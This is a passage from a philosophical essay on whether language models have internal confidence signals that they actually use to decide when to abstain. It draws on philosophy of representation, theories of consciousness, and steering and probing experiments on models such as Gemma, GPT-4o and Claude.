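Other philosophers accept the condition of use but disagree about the rest. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies all three of Harding's conditions to neural networks. It describes a network that almost computes whether two things are the same. When the network gives a wrong answer, it is natural to say that it misrepresented two different inputs as the same, which helps explain the mistake. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps similar conditions on information and use but drops the one on misrepresentation. It also objects that Harding ties every representation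 to a particular task, which makes the resulting explanations less general.

This last disagreement has practical consequences for studying confidence. Under Harding's approach, a researcher could conclude that a state represents the model's chance of being correct on trivia questions, but would need a separate test for arithmetic. That claim is modest, but experiments can check it. The more general claim, that the state represents confidence across tasks, would resemble the finding that single neurons in the rat's orbitofrontal cortex signal confidence about both odors and sounds.

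Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, come closer to the subject of confidence. They want to know whether a model internally tags statements as true or false, or marks them with some level of confidence, and uses the tag in working out what to write. They propose four requirements for calling such a tag belief-like:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about things the model should know.
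- **Coherence:** it changes little when someone rephrases a statement, and it respects logic and probability.
- **Uniformity:** the same method of decoding works across different subjects.
- **Use:** the model tends to use it in a role appropriate for belief when it determines its output.

High accuracy isn't enough to show that a probe detects truth, because other properties correlate with truth. Most statements that researchers can use as test items are true, easy to verify online and widely believed. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that some truth probes with over 80 percent accuracy dropped to between 40 and 60 percent once the test included negated sentences. A confidence probe could fail in a similar way by detecting whether a question is about a famous topic, since models tend to answer such questions correctly.

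To test whether a model uses the tag, Herrmann and Levinstein suggest changing it and seeing whether the model's performance suffers. For example, a researcher could ask a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain, while pushing its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" toward falsehood. The model might then recommend the newspaper instead of the umbrella.

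They admit that belief is harder to test than grammar, because its effects depend on what else is going on in the model. True beliefs help an honest speaker and a liar alike, but the two say different things. Confidence has the same problem. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and declining earns nothing. A model with confidence C does best to answer when

C > k / (1 + k)

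If k is 3, the threshold is 0.75, so raising the model's confidence signal from 0.6 to 0.9 should turn a refusal into an answer. If k is 1, the threshold is 0.5 and the model should answer either way. If wrong answers carry no penalty, the model should always answer, and changing the signal would have no effect on refusals.

Herrmann and Levinstein think a representation can meet each requirement to a greater or lesser degree, and they justify the requirements partly by their usefulness to people studying models. They don't claim to have found the essence of belief. If no state in a model came close to meeting the requirements, they would conclude that talking about the model's beliefs isn't very helpful.

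### Signals that are idle but available

The model that has no reason to decline is an objection to premise 2. Its confidence signal has no effect now, but it would have one if wrong answers were penalized. Baker and colleagues give an example from working memory. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex may keep information active for several seconds and then have no effect on behavior because the animal turns out not to need it, yet it would be odd to say that the animal wasn't remembering anything.

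The premise holds if "reads" includes readers that are connected to the signal but currently idle. This connection can be tested fairly clearly in a language model, because the weights normally stay fixed while the model answers. The model already has a consumer for the signal if new instructions or a different scoring rule are enough to make the signal affect refusals, but not if that would take more training to change the weights.

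Under this rule, a signal that a linear probe can easily read doesn't yet count as confidence. It is usable, meaning that further training could probably connect it to a consumer. Baker and colleagues point out that engineers rely on usable information when they adapt a trained network to a new task, since the network only has to contain the right information in a convenient form. They also say that usable information supports an account of how a system could *possibly* work, but that explaining how it actually works requires evidence that the information is used. Premise 2 is about how a system actually works, so potential consumers don't refute it.

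Prompting with examples falls in between, because models can pick up new patterns from a prompt without any change to their weights. If the signal started to affect refusals only after the model had processed fifty worked examples of declining when unsure, it would be hard to say whether the prompt had revealed a consumer or created one.

Availability also depends on where in the model the signal occurs. In the models Herrmann and Levinstein describe, information flows only from earlier layers to later ones and from earlier tokens to later ones. A confidence signal in a middle layer can influence every later layer, for the current token and for later ones. A signal that first appears in the last layer can directly affect only the probabilities for the next token, and could reach the rest of the model only through the token the software picks. So two signals could be equally easy to decode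 even though one has far fewer possible consumers.

### Copies that hide a consumer

Redundant copies of a signal can hide a consumer in a model, as they can in a brain. This makes it harder to establish that a given state is unread, which is necessary to apply premise 2, but it doesn't show that any premise is false.

Suppose a model has four copies of a confidence signal, all at 0.6, and a process that averages them and makes the model decline to answer when the average is below 0.7. If a researcher raises one copy to 0.9, the average rises only to 0.675 and the model still declines, so nothing appears to use that copy. If the researcher raises two copies to 0.9, the average reaches 0.75 and the model answers.

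A backup signal that takes over only when the main signal fails is similar to an idle signal. It has a consumer because the connection exists.

This is a smaller problem for models than for animals. A drug or a pulse of light usually affects a whole region of the brain, and the animal remembers the previous trial. In a model, researchers can precisely change any combination of parts of its activity and rerun the same question from the same starting point. They could still miss a copy of the signal they don't know how to decode. A failed attempt to change behavior is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, though it becomes stronger evidence as researchers change more copies at once.

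### Whether every activation passes the test

The opposite worry is that the test is far too easy to pass. In a layered network, every number in one layer feeds into the next. If having a consumer only means that something downstream responds to the state, almost everything in a language model has a consumer.

A little mathematics shows how serious this is. Let h be the list of numbers for one token at some layer, and let w be the direction that a probe uses to estimate confidence, scaled to have a length of 1. Let g be a list that gives the sensitivity of some output, such as the score for a refusal, to each number in h. Pushing the activity a small distance a along w changes that output by about

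a (g · w) = a |g| cos θ

where |g| is the length of g and θ is the angle between g and w. The effect is zero only if the two directions are exactly perpendicular, which would be a remarkable coincidence. In a model with 4,096 numbers per token, the cosine for a direction picked at random is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64, in size. A random push therefore has roughly one sixty-fourth of the effect of the best-aimed push of the same size. That is small, but it isn't nothing, and a large enough push in almost any direction will change what the model writes.

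This objection applies to some statements of the condition of use. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) states Harding's condition in full but then explains it informally as the idea that representations cause the model's behavior. Nearly any state would satisfy the informal version taken alone.

Comparing the effect of the probe's direction with the effects of random ones is an obvious first step, but a large effect wouldn't be enough to show that the direction encodes confidence. The direction that encodes whether a question is in French or English presumably has a large effect on the output too, and it isn't confidence. As in animals, a signal counts as confidence only if its effects fit that interpretation, and Baker and colleagues make the same point about representations in general. Raising a confidence signal should make a model decline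 less and check less, without changing the answer itself. If raising the signal changed the answer from "Lyon" to "Paris", the signal would look more like part of the evidence for an answer than an estimate of whether the answer is right.

The argument can meet this objection if two of its steps are revised. Premise 2 becomes the claim that a state explains none of the relevant behavior unless something responds to it in a way that would make sense if the state represented the chance of being correct. The conclusion gains the same condition. The argument is still valid, and premise 2 is still plausible, because a state that affects only the choice of language doesn't explain why a model declines hard questions. However, researchers now have to say in advance what a more confident model would do, which depends on the task and the model's goal.

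Baker and colleagues use the term misuse for a response that is systematic but wrong. A person wearing glasses that shift the visual scene sideways still has good information about where a cup is, but reaches to one side of it. A model might likewise have an accurate signal of low confidence and respond by sounding *more* certain. If the same signal also made the model check its work more often, we could fairly say that the model represents its low confidence but misreports it. But if every response to the signal were suited to high confidence instead, there would be little reason to say that it represented low confidence.

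### States that might matter morally

The remaining objection concerns the consequences of adopting the strict standard in premise 3. If a state must explain behavior before anyone will compare it with an animal's confidence, people might soon apply the same rule to pain, which helps explain why a dog guards an injured paw. Someone could then argue that an unread state in a model can't be analogous to pain, and that nobody needs to worry about it.

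That last step doesn't follow. The argument compares states by what they explain about behavior, and none of its premises concerns what it takes to feel something. A state that isn't analogous to an animal's in what it explains could still matter for another reason.

A paralyzed person's pain still has consumers even if the person can't move, because it causes fear and leaves memories. A real counterexample to the requirement would be a feeling with no effects at all, not even on what the person thinks or later reports. Nobody could tell a researcher about such a feeling, so it is very hard to find out whether any exist. Researchers therefore have to rely on a theory of consciousness to judge whether a state without a consumer could be conscious, and the theories disagree.

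### What theories of consciousness require

According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious because the system represents itself as being in that state. In the best-known version, by the philosopher David Rosenthal, a person's desire for coffee is conscious when they have a thought, usually an unconscious one, that they want coffee.

Rosenthal (2008), in *Consciousness and its function*, argues that this additional thought does little for thoughts and desires, even in reasoning or planning. People often solve problems without thinking about them consciously. Rosenthal also cites an experiment in which people made better complex consumer choices after deliberating unconsciously, though other laboratories have had trouble repeating results of this kind. His more basic argument is that a thought is rational because of its content and its connections with other thoughts. These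 are the same when the thought is unconscious, so making it conscious adds little.

Rosenthal allows that consciousness may have effects, but they may be too small and varied to benefit an organism reliably. His argument also doesn't cover perception and sensation. Even about thinking, not every higher-order theorist agrees with him. *The utility of conscious thinking on higher-order theory* (2012) argues that the higher-order states involved in conscious thinking have a significant cognitive function.

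Under Rosenthal's theory, a confidence signal is conscious only if the system also has a thought that it is in that confidence state. It isn't enough for the signal to be accurate or to control how long a rat waits. A signal that nothing reads couldn't cause such a thought. But the thought could be useless, so a confidence state could be conscious without helping the system to wait, learn or search. Rosenthal even allows that a person can have the thought, and with it the conscious experience, when the state it is about doesn't exist.

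Peter Carruthers once defended a theory that depends much more on consumers. In *Explaining the phenomena*, he proposes that an experience is conscious when its content is held in a short-term memory store where several other systems can use it. One of those systems must be able to think about the experience as an experience. That system doesn't have to be doing so at the time, so someone can consciously see a tree without having a separate thought about every leaf.

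To explain how a thought that never happens could make an experience feel like anything, Carruthers borrows Millikan's idea that what a state represents depends partly on its consumers. On his account, a perception of green also comes to represent *seeming* green if it is available to a system that understands the difference between how things are and how they seem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* illustrates how consumers can change what a state represents. It describes devices that turn a camera's image into patterns of touch on a blind person's back. At first the wearer feels only tickling. After controlling the camera for a while, the wearer begins to perceive objects at a distance, although the skin receives the same kind of stimulation.

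Rosenthal objects that being disposed to have a thought doesn't make anyone aware of anything. One reply is that people can know things they have never thought about, such as that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. Carruthers has since given up higher-order theories, though he still thinks the dispositional kind is better than Rosenthal's.

An unread confidence signal would clearly fail Carruthers's earlier test, but an idle one could pass. The test is also much stricter than the four-step argument's requirement of a consumer. Children start to distinguish appearance from reality at around three or four. If rats can't make this distinction, their confidence isn't conscious on this theory, even though it has a consumer that sets how long they wait.

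The neuroscientist Hakwan Lau has developed a different version called perceptual reality monitoring. Activity in the brain's perceptual systems can come from the outside world, imagination, memory or random noise. In this theory, a monitoring mechanism distinguishes these sources, and a perception is conscious when the mechanism marks it as reliable. Michel's *The perceptual reality monitoring theory* presents this as a way to explain how someone who sees an apple becomes aware of seeing it.

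In a 2006 study, Lau and Passingham showed people shapes followed by masks that made the shapes hard to see. In two of the conditions, people identified the shapes equally well, but in one of these they more often said they had seen the shape rather than guessed. Defenders of the theory conclude that consciousness can change while task performance stays the same.

They still require the monitor to send its output to a consumer, a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions, because part of consciously seeing an apple is being strongly inclined to believe that an apple is there. If no system used the signal, it would not mark anything as real. Even the confidence signal in the odor task may be the wrong kind, because a rat can have a perfectly reliable perception of a smell and still be unsure which of its two components is stronger.

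Butlin, Long and colleagues used several theories of consciousness to compile a list of 14 indicators for assessing AI systems. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), their 2023 report concluded that no AI system at the time was conscious, but that there was no obvious technical barrier to building one with the indicators. Four of the indicators come from higher-order theories. One is a monitor that distinguishes reliable perceptual representations from noise. Another is agency guided by a general system for forming beliefs and choosing actions, which has a strong tendency to update beliefs to fit the monitor's output.

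The second of these indicators effectively describes a consumer. An unread confidence signal could contribute at most to the first, and perhaps not even to that, since estimating whether an answer is correct may not count as monitoring perception. But missing an indicator doesn't settle whether a system is conscious. *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), the follow-up by Butlin and colleagues, presents the indicators as a way to adjust how likely that seems. According to *From cacophony to hierarchy*, the follow-up also extends the method to theories on which running the right computation isn't enough for consciousness.

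### Definition, evidence or condition on consciousness

The claim that a confidence state must have a consumer can mean different things. One is that having a consumer is part of what a confidence state *is*. The four-step argument supports this reading best. If the concept is meant to explain how a system handles the risk of being wrong, a state that plays no part in handling that risk isn't a confidence state, however well a probe can read it.

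Someone could still reject premise 3 by defining a confidence state as anything that accurately tracks the chance of being correct. Neither side would be making a factual mistake, but the narrower definition seems more useful here because it distinguishes the rat's signal from a pattern that only an experimenter has noticed. But the narrower definition shouldn't require a separate part of the network that reads the signal. On Shea's theory, for instance, the state's relation to the world only has to help explain how the whole system succeeds.

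Others may treat a consumer only as *evidence* that a state is confidence. Training gives some support for this view, because it adjusts a model's weights according to their effect on the output and so does not directly reinforce an estimate of correctness that never affects the output. Such an estimate could still arise as a by-product of something else, such as a measure of how familiar a topic is.

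On this view the argument's conclusion is too strong, because a missing piece of evidence doesn't rule anything out. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a certain state is confidence. An experiment that changes the state would produce the expected behavior 80 percent of the time if the state is confidence and 10 percent of the time if it isn't. A positive result raises the probability to 77 percent, and a negative one lowers it to 9 percent. If hidden copies mean that the experiment would detect confidence only half the time, a negative result lowers the probability only to 19 percent. This is a sensible way to handle uncertain experiments, but it requires some other account of what makes a state confidence, which the three premises don't provide.

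The argument does not support the strongest claim, that a confidence state must have a consumer to be *conscious*, because its premises are about what explains behavior. It would need the further premise that only states with such an explanatory role can be conscious, which is close to what Rosenthal and the defenders of reality monitoring disagree about. Finding a consumer would not show that a state is conscious either. A process that made a model decline whenever a number fell below 0.7 would satisfy the four-step argument, but all of these theories would leave open whether the model was conscious of being unsure.

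## Whether language models use confidence to decide when to abstain

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues reported in *Language models (mostly) know what they know* that large language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct. Later work found similar information in models' internal activity. For example, Gottesman and Geva (2024) trained probes on the activity a name produces in a model. The probes' scores correlated with how accurately the model answered questions about the person or thing named.

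These results left open whether a model uses such information to decide whether to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* by letting models abstain, or decline to answer. The design resembles the opt-out tasks for animals, except that researchers can ask a model the same question with and without the option to decline, and so learn what it would have answered.

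### The same questions with and without a way out

Kumaran and colleagues took 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and gave each one four possible answers. One question was about who received an engineering award in 2010, and its options were the winner, a similar wrong answer, the chemist Linus Pauling and "Golden Gate".

In the first of four phases, the model had to pick an answer. The researchers measured its confidence from the probability it gave to the option it chose. Raw probabilities tend to be much too high, so they divided the model's score z for each option by a constant τ before converting the scores to probabilities:

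C_i = e^(z_i/τ) / Σ_j e^(z_j/τ)

They set τ using 1,000 other questions, so that the resulting probabilities matched the model's actual accuracy as closely as possible. For GPT-4o, τ was 4.1. If one option's score is 4 points above each of the other three, its raw probability is 0.95, but its calibrated probability is 0.47. The researchers also measured verbal confidence. In a separate run, they showed the model the question and its own answer, and it picked one of ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

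The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain. The prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer among the options and that it was better to be safe than sorry. In fact, every question had a correct answer.

| Model | Correct when it had to answer | Abstained when it could | Correct among questions it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 27.2% | 57.1% |
| Qwen 80B | 65.8% | 43.8% | 71.4% |
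| GPT-4o | 63.7% | 56.6% | 69.1% |
| DeepSeek 671B | 67.7% | 82.0% | 76.7% |

The last column is each model's correct answers divided by all its answers. For Gemma and Qwen, Kumaran and colleagues give slightly higher figures of 60.5 and 73.1 percent. All four models were slightly more accurate when they could abstain. By abstaining, GPT-4o avoided 229 errors and gave up 337 correct answers. It would have got about 60 percent of the declined questions right, compared with 69 percent of those it answered. Abstaining this way improves its score only if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 1.5 times the credit for a correct one.

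To see what predicted abstention, the researchers fitted a logistic model to each model's choices. With confidence C from the first phase as the only predictor, the result for GPT-4o was

P(abstain) = 1 / (1 + e^−(2.75 − 4.87C))

This gives a 69 percent chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.4 and a 24 percent chance at 0.8. Abstaining and answering are equally likely at a confidence of 0.56. Kumaran and colleagues put this point at 0.77 for GPT-4o, apparently from a version with more predictors. For the other models, it ranges from 0.38 in Gemma to 0.74 in DeepSeek.

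Question difficulty might explain both low confidence and abstention, so the researchers measured it as the share of 20 runs, with the options shuffled, in which GPT-4o answered correctly. They also measured how much relevant text a Wikipedia search found and summarized each question's topic and wording numerically. Confidence predicted GPT-4o's abstentions far better than any of these measures, with a standardized effect about ten times as large, but it left most of the variation in GPT-4o's choices unexplained.

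Verbal confidence predicted correctness poorly. Given one right and one wrong answer, it ranked the right one higher only 53 to 60 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 63 to 75 percent for calibrated probability. Yet in all four models, adding verbal confidence to calibrated probability improved the prediction of abstention. Verbal confidence therefore reflects something that affects whether a model abstains but is missing from its answer probabilities, and this seems to have little to do with whether the answer is right.

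In the final phase, each model received an instruction to answer only if it was more than T percent confident, with T ranging from 0 to 100. All four models abstained more as T rose, and their confidence from the first phase still predicted which questions they abstained on. But they didn't follow the instruction exactly. When GPT-4o's confidence was 80 percent, it was equally likely to answer or abstain at a T of about 46, whereas a model that followed the instruction literally would switch at 80. DeepSeek came closer, switching at about 76.

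The weights did not change between phases, so these models already had some process that could connect confidence to abstention in different ways on request. But in this phase the researchers varied the threshold and not the confidence, so the link between confidence and abstention is still a correlation.

The results also depend on getting models to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues tested a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, but excluded it because it abstained on only 4 percent of questions. In the threshold phase, Gemma abstained less than 5 percent of the time under the original prompt until T reached 80. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the prompt and used the one that produced the most abstention at a T of 100. Excluding a model with too few abstentions to analyze is reasonable, but it means the finding that confidence predicts abstention "in every model" covers only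 models that abstain fairly often. The results don't show whether Llama's abstentions would follow a confidence signal under a different prompt.

### Steering Gemma toward and away from abstention

The remaining phase tested whether changing Gemma's internal activity would change how often it abstained. For each question that offered the option to abstain, the researchers calculated a margin, the calibrated probability of the best answer minus that of abstaining:

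m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C_abstain

They kept only the questions that Gemma had answered correctly. They chose 25 from the 75 with the largest margins and 25 from the 75 with the smallest, so that Gemma's choices were spread about evenly over the four option numbers in both groups. Then they averaged the activity at the last token of the prompt within each group and subtracted the low-margin average from the high-margin average to get their steering vector.

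On 500 other questions, they added this vector to the activity at one layer, or subtracted it to push the other way. The strongest push was only about 6 percent of the usual size of the activity. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28 percent of questions. The strongest push lowered this to 7 percent when directed toward high confidence and raised it to 66.5 percent when directed toward low confidence, both averaged over layers 30 to 40.

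Such a small intervention would be unlikely to have this large an effect if the vector had no particular relation to abstention. As the model answered more questions, its accuracy on them fell from 59 to 54 percent, as expected if it had started answering questions it was less sure of.

Steering could make Gemma more confident in its answers, or it could change how much confidence it requires before answering. Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis to separate these possibilities. Their first mediator was the change in the margin:

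M₁ = Δ max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − ΔC_abstain

The second was a change in policy, meaning how likely Gemma was to abstain at a given level of confidence. They attribute 67 percent of the effect to the first, which they call confidence redistribution, and 26 percent to the second.

The direct and indirect effects add up to more than the total effect, so these percentages are not shares of a whole. On the scale of the logistic model, the total effect is −0.82, the two indirect effects are −0.55 and −0.22, and the direct effect is −0.32. These three effects are 67%, 26% and 39% of the total, or 132% altogether. Kumaran and colleagues note that effects in a logistic model need not add up and that only their relative sizes are meaningful.

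### What the steering vector may encode

M₁ is a weak test of whether confidence is responsible because it includes the probability of abstaining. In this experiment, Gemma always gives the option with the highest probability, so it abstains exactly when C_abstain is larger than the probability of every answer, which makes the margin m negative. Without steering, the best answer had an average probability of 0.37 and abstaining had 0.25, a margin of 0.12. If steering changes these to 0.29 and 0.32, the margin becomes −0.03 and the model abstains. M₁ therefore measures a change in the quantity that determines the choice, so steering could work through M₁ even if confidence played no part.

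A more informative mediator would leave out the probability of abstaining. The researchers could rescale the probabilities of the four real answers to add up to 1 and test whether steering changes the largest. If steering makes Gemma abstain without changing how strongly it favors one answer over the others, a change in confidence would be a poor explanation for the abstention.

The steering vector has a similar problem. In the high-margin group, the best answer had an average probability of 0.64 and abstaining had 0.12. In the low-margin group, the figures were 0.29 and 0.27. The groups therefore differ both in confidence and in how close Gemma came to abstaining. The vector may encode confidence, a tendency to pick the fifth option, or both, and any of these would produce the observed result.

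The controls rule out some other interpretations. Because only correct answers were used, the vector can't simply encode the difference between right and wrong. Balancing the option numbers keeps it from encoding a preference for, say, option 2 over option 3. Controlling for question difficulty also changed the mediation result little. But none of these controls separates confidence from an inclination to abstain.

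Kumaran and colleagues built their steering vector from trials with an abstain option because a vector should come from the setting in which it will be used. This choice may strengthen the vector's effect, but it makes the effect harder to interpret. They could have matched the two groups of trials on the probability of abstaining, so that only confidence in the answer differed. They could also have built the vector from the first phase, which had no abstain option, and tested whether it changed abstention in the second.

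The prompt in the second phase warned that some questions might have no correct answer. A model might therefore pick the fifth option because it judges all four answers to be wrong, and it could in principle make that judgment with high confidence.

Recordings from the first phase also suggest that abstention depends on more than confidence. Just before Gemma chose an answer, with no option to abstain in the prompt, its activity already predicted which questions it would later decline. The activity added much to what calibrated probability and verbal confidence together could predict, even after the researchers accounted for the full set of answer probabilities. A probe trained to predict correctness from the same activity added nothing to the two confidence measures when predicting abstention, which makes it less likely that the extra information is a better estimate of Gemma's confidence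 in being right.

### Confidence or readiness to commit

A June 2026 follow-up, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), extended the work to newer models, including Gemma 4, Gemini Flash 3 and Kimi K2. It has the same lead author, so it isn't an independent replication. Models first answered a question and reported their confidence, without any mention of abstaining. Later, each model saw its own answer and decided whether to give it to a user or reply "I don't know".

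Kumaran measured how well each confidence measure predicted two things, using the area under the curve (AUROC). The difference is

gap = AUROC for abstention − AUROC for correctness

The average gap for verbal confidence was 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale. The average was close to zero for calibrated probability. Kumaran concludes that verbal confidence mainly reflects how ready a model is to commit to its answer, and only secondarily whether the answer is right.

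The gap alone doesn't establish this, as Kumaran acknowledges. Suppose a model's confidence is perfectly calibrated and it abstains whenever confidence falls below 0.7. Confidence then predicts abstention with an AUROC of 1, but it predicts correctness with an AUROC below 1, because some answers with a confidence of 0.8 are wrong.

Kumaran therefore removed from verbal confidence the part it shared with calibrated probability. In the models that answered without step-by-step reasoning, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Kumaran argues that if verbal confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither.

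That argument works if the noise enters only when the model reports its confidence. Noise in the estimate that the model uses to decide would affect the decision too. Suppose the estimate is the sum of real evidence and random error in equal parts, and the model declines to answer the half of the questions with the lowest estimates. Removing the evidence perfectly would leave only the error, which would predict abstention with an AUROC of 0.83 and correctness with an AUROC of 0.5, or chance. Kumaran found the same pattern in a weaker form. That result could therefore come from a model that uses an inaccurate confidence signal or from one that has a separate readiness to commit. To distinguish the two, researchers would have to test whether the same state also affects other behavior in the way confidence should.

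The internal evidence comes mainly from Gemma 4 31B. Immediately after the model answered, and before any mention of abstaining, a linear probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether it would later abstain. A probe for whether the answer was correct reached only 0.66. The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions in the model's activity (a cosine of −0.01).

Kumaran then built two steering vectors from this same point after the answer. One was the difference in activity between answers with high and low verbal confidence, and the other was the difference between answers with high and low calibrated probability. Kumaran removed from each vector the part it shared with the other. Steering toward low verbal confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering toward high verbal confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15 percent of questions without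 steering. Steering along the calibrated-probability vector also changed how often the model abstained.

This is better evidence that the model uses confidence than the earlier steering experiment, because neither vector came from trials that offered a chance to abstain. The verbal-confidence vector could still encode readiness to commit, but this is harder to argue for the calibrated-probability vector, since calibrated probability predicts abstention only about as well as it predicts correctness. At least in Gemma 4, something related to the evidence for an answer probably affects whether the model commits to it. Kumaran did not repeat the test in Gemma 3, where the two vectors were too similar to separate.

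### Familiar names and the default refusal

Models may also decline to answer because they don't recognize a name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of this in small versions of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's activity as a combination of a few features from a large collection. Each feature is a direction in the activity, and many have a meaning people can identify.

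The researchers asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong. Some features were active almost only on known names, and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four categories. One feature responded to "Michael Joordan" but not to "Michael Jordan", and to the invented film "20 Angry Men" but not to "12 Angry Men".

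Pushing Gemma 2 2B's activity along the unknown-name feature made it refuse almost every question about unfamiliar names, and could also make it refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Pushing along the known-name feature reduced refusals slightly. The model normally declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who doesn't exist, but it made up an answer when pushed along the known-name feature. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The effects were weaker in the larger models. The pushes were about twice the normal size of the activity and might have disrupted the model in general, so Ferrando and colleagues also pushed equally hard along ten randomly chosen features for comparison.

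The researchers found the features in the version of Gemma 2 trained only to predict text, but the features also affected refusals in the chat version. Later training apparently connected an existing familiarity signal to refusals. This fits the idea that a signal can be decodable before the model uses it, and that training can teach the model to use it.

Anthropic researchers found a similar arrangement in Claude 3.5 Haiku in March 2025 by tracing how features influence one another as the model answers. Features for the assistant's role activate a "can't answer" feature, so the model declines by default. Features for familiar names suppress this default. By changing the activity of the known-answer and unknown-answer features, the researchers could make the model answer as if it had information it lacked, or decline when it had the information.

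The mechanism can also misfire without any intervention, when the model treats a familiar name as a sign that it can answer. When the researchers asked the model to name a paper by a particular author, the familiar name suppressed the default refusal, but the model couldn't recall a paper and made one up.

Familiarity with a name is different from confidence in an answer. A model might reliably name the sport Michael Jordan played but be unable to name his fourth-grade teacher. His name is equally familiar in both questions, but a good confidence estimate would be much higher for the first. Familiarity also arises before the model chooses an answer, so a model that declines because of it may, like the apes that looked into the tubes, be responding to a lack of information rather than to doubt about a choice.

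Ferrando and colleagues found that strengthening the unknown-name feature made later parts of the network, including those that retrieve facts about the name, pay less attention to it. The feature therefore affected what the model could recall, which a pure confidence signal shouldn't do, as well as whether it answered. This makes familiarity look more like one of the inputs to an answer than an estimate of whether the answer is right.

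Kumaran's recordings from Gemma 4 suggest that familiarity explains only part of abstention. A probe predicted later abstention with an AUROC of 0.68 at the end of the question, before the model had answered, and 0.94 after the answer. Recognizing a name could contribute to the first figure, but much of the information appeared only once the model had an answer to evaluate.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature that seems closer to confidence in an answer. They looked at activity just before the chat models began to answer, excluding questions the models refused. In an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one feature distinguished upcoming right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. Because the analysis included only answered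 questions, this information was often present without preventing an error.

### When decodable correctness doesn't govern the answer

A model's output probabilities can carry information about whether its answer is right even when its stated confidence is almost useless. When Kumaran asked Gemma 4 to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 on difficult science and mathematics questions, it answered 100 more than 98 percent of the time. None of the four models that answered these questions without step-by-step reasoning got even half of them right. Gemma 4's calibrated probabilities still separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance, and it was more likely to abstain later on questions it had answered wrong. Its decision to abstain therefore used some information that its stated confidence lacked.

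Ferrando and colleagues saw a related mismatch when they asked Gemma 2 2B whether it was sure it knew a person, film, city or song. The model leaned toward "yes" even for names it didn't know. Steering the model with the known-name and unknown-name features changed this answer only slightly, although the unknown-name feature strongly affected refusals.

In tests from January 2026, several frontier models almost never abstained, even when the penalty for a wrong answer was so high that frequent abstention was the best policy. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9, and abstaining scores 0, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. A model that answers everything and is right 60 percent of the time loses an average of 3 points per question.

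This seems to conflict with the threshold experiment, in which all four models abstained more as the required confidence rose. One possible explanation is that the threshold prompt stated the required confidence, whereas a model told only the penalty has to work out the threshold itself. The models may have a process that compares confidence with a stated threshold but fail to work out a sensible threshold from the penalty. If so, better instructions could improve their behavior without making their confidence more accurate.

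Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, investigate whether prompts can help models decide when to abstain. They argue that models give confident wrong answers partly because common scoring rules reward answering more than admitting uncertainty. Their prompts state the rewards for answering and abstaining and add principles that encourage humility, without changing the model. If a prompt made abstention follow confidence more closely, that would suggest the model already had a connection between the two.

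In other cases, the information an observer uses may not be available to the model when it states its confidence. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that DeepSeek R1-32B was regularly overconfident when it answered first and then rated its confidence. Semantic entropy, which an observer measures by sampling many answers and checking how much their meanings vary, remained reliable. But a model producing a single answer has no access to the other samples.

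When Podolak and Verma made the model reason at length before its final answer, its stated confidence became much more reliable, even on simple factual questions that normally need no reasoning. A separate model that read only this reasoning gave very similar confidence ratings. The first model's ratings may therefore have come largely from the alternatives it had written down, rather than from a hidden internal signal.

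## Confidence in language models' effort, search and training

The written reasoning that made DeepSeek R1-32B's stated confidence more reliable takes time and computing power, so a model has to stop at some point. Reasoning models, which are trained to write out their reasoning this way, often continue long after they have an answer. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models on mathematics, science and general knowledge questions. In 84 to 89 percent of attempts, the model proposed only one answer, but proposed it about five to nine times before finishing.

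Like a rat waiting at the port, a reasoning model can continue or quit. But a confident rat should wait longer, while a confident model should stop sooner because it has less to gain from more reasoning. More reasoning is therefore closer to a second look, and the rat's departure is closer to giving up on a problem that the model probably can't solve. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) describes software that ends the reasoning either when a confidence score passes an upper threshold or when the score stays too low for too long, as it does on an unsolvable problem.

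### Software that decides when to stop

In *Conformal Thinking*, software outside the model reads the confidence signal and acts on it. The same is true in the best-known experiment of this kind, *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, in which Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small probes to estimate, from a model's activity at each intermediate answer, whether that answer was correct. For one 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the probe ranked a right answer above a wrong one more than 90 percent of the time.

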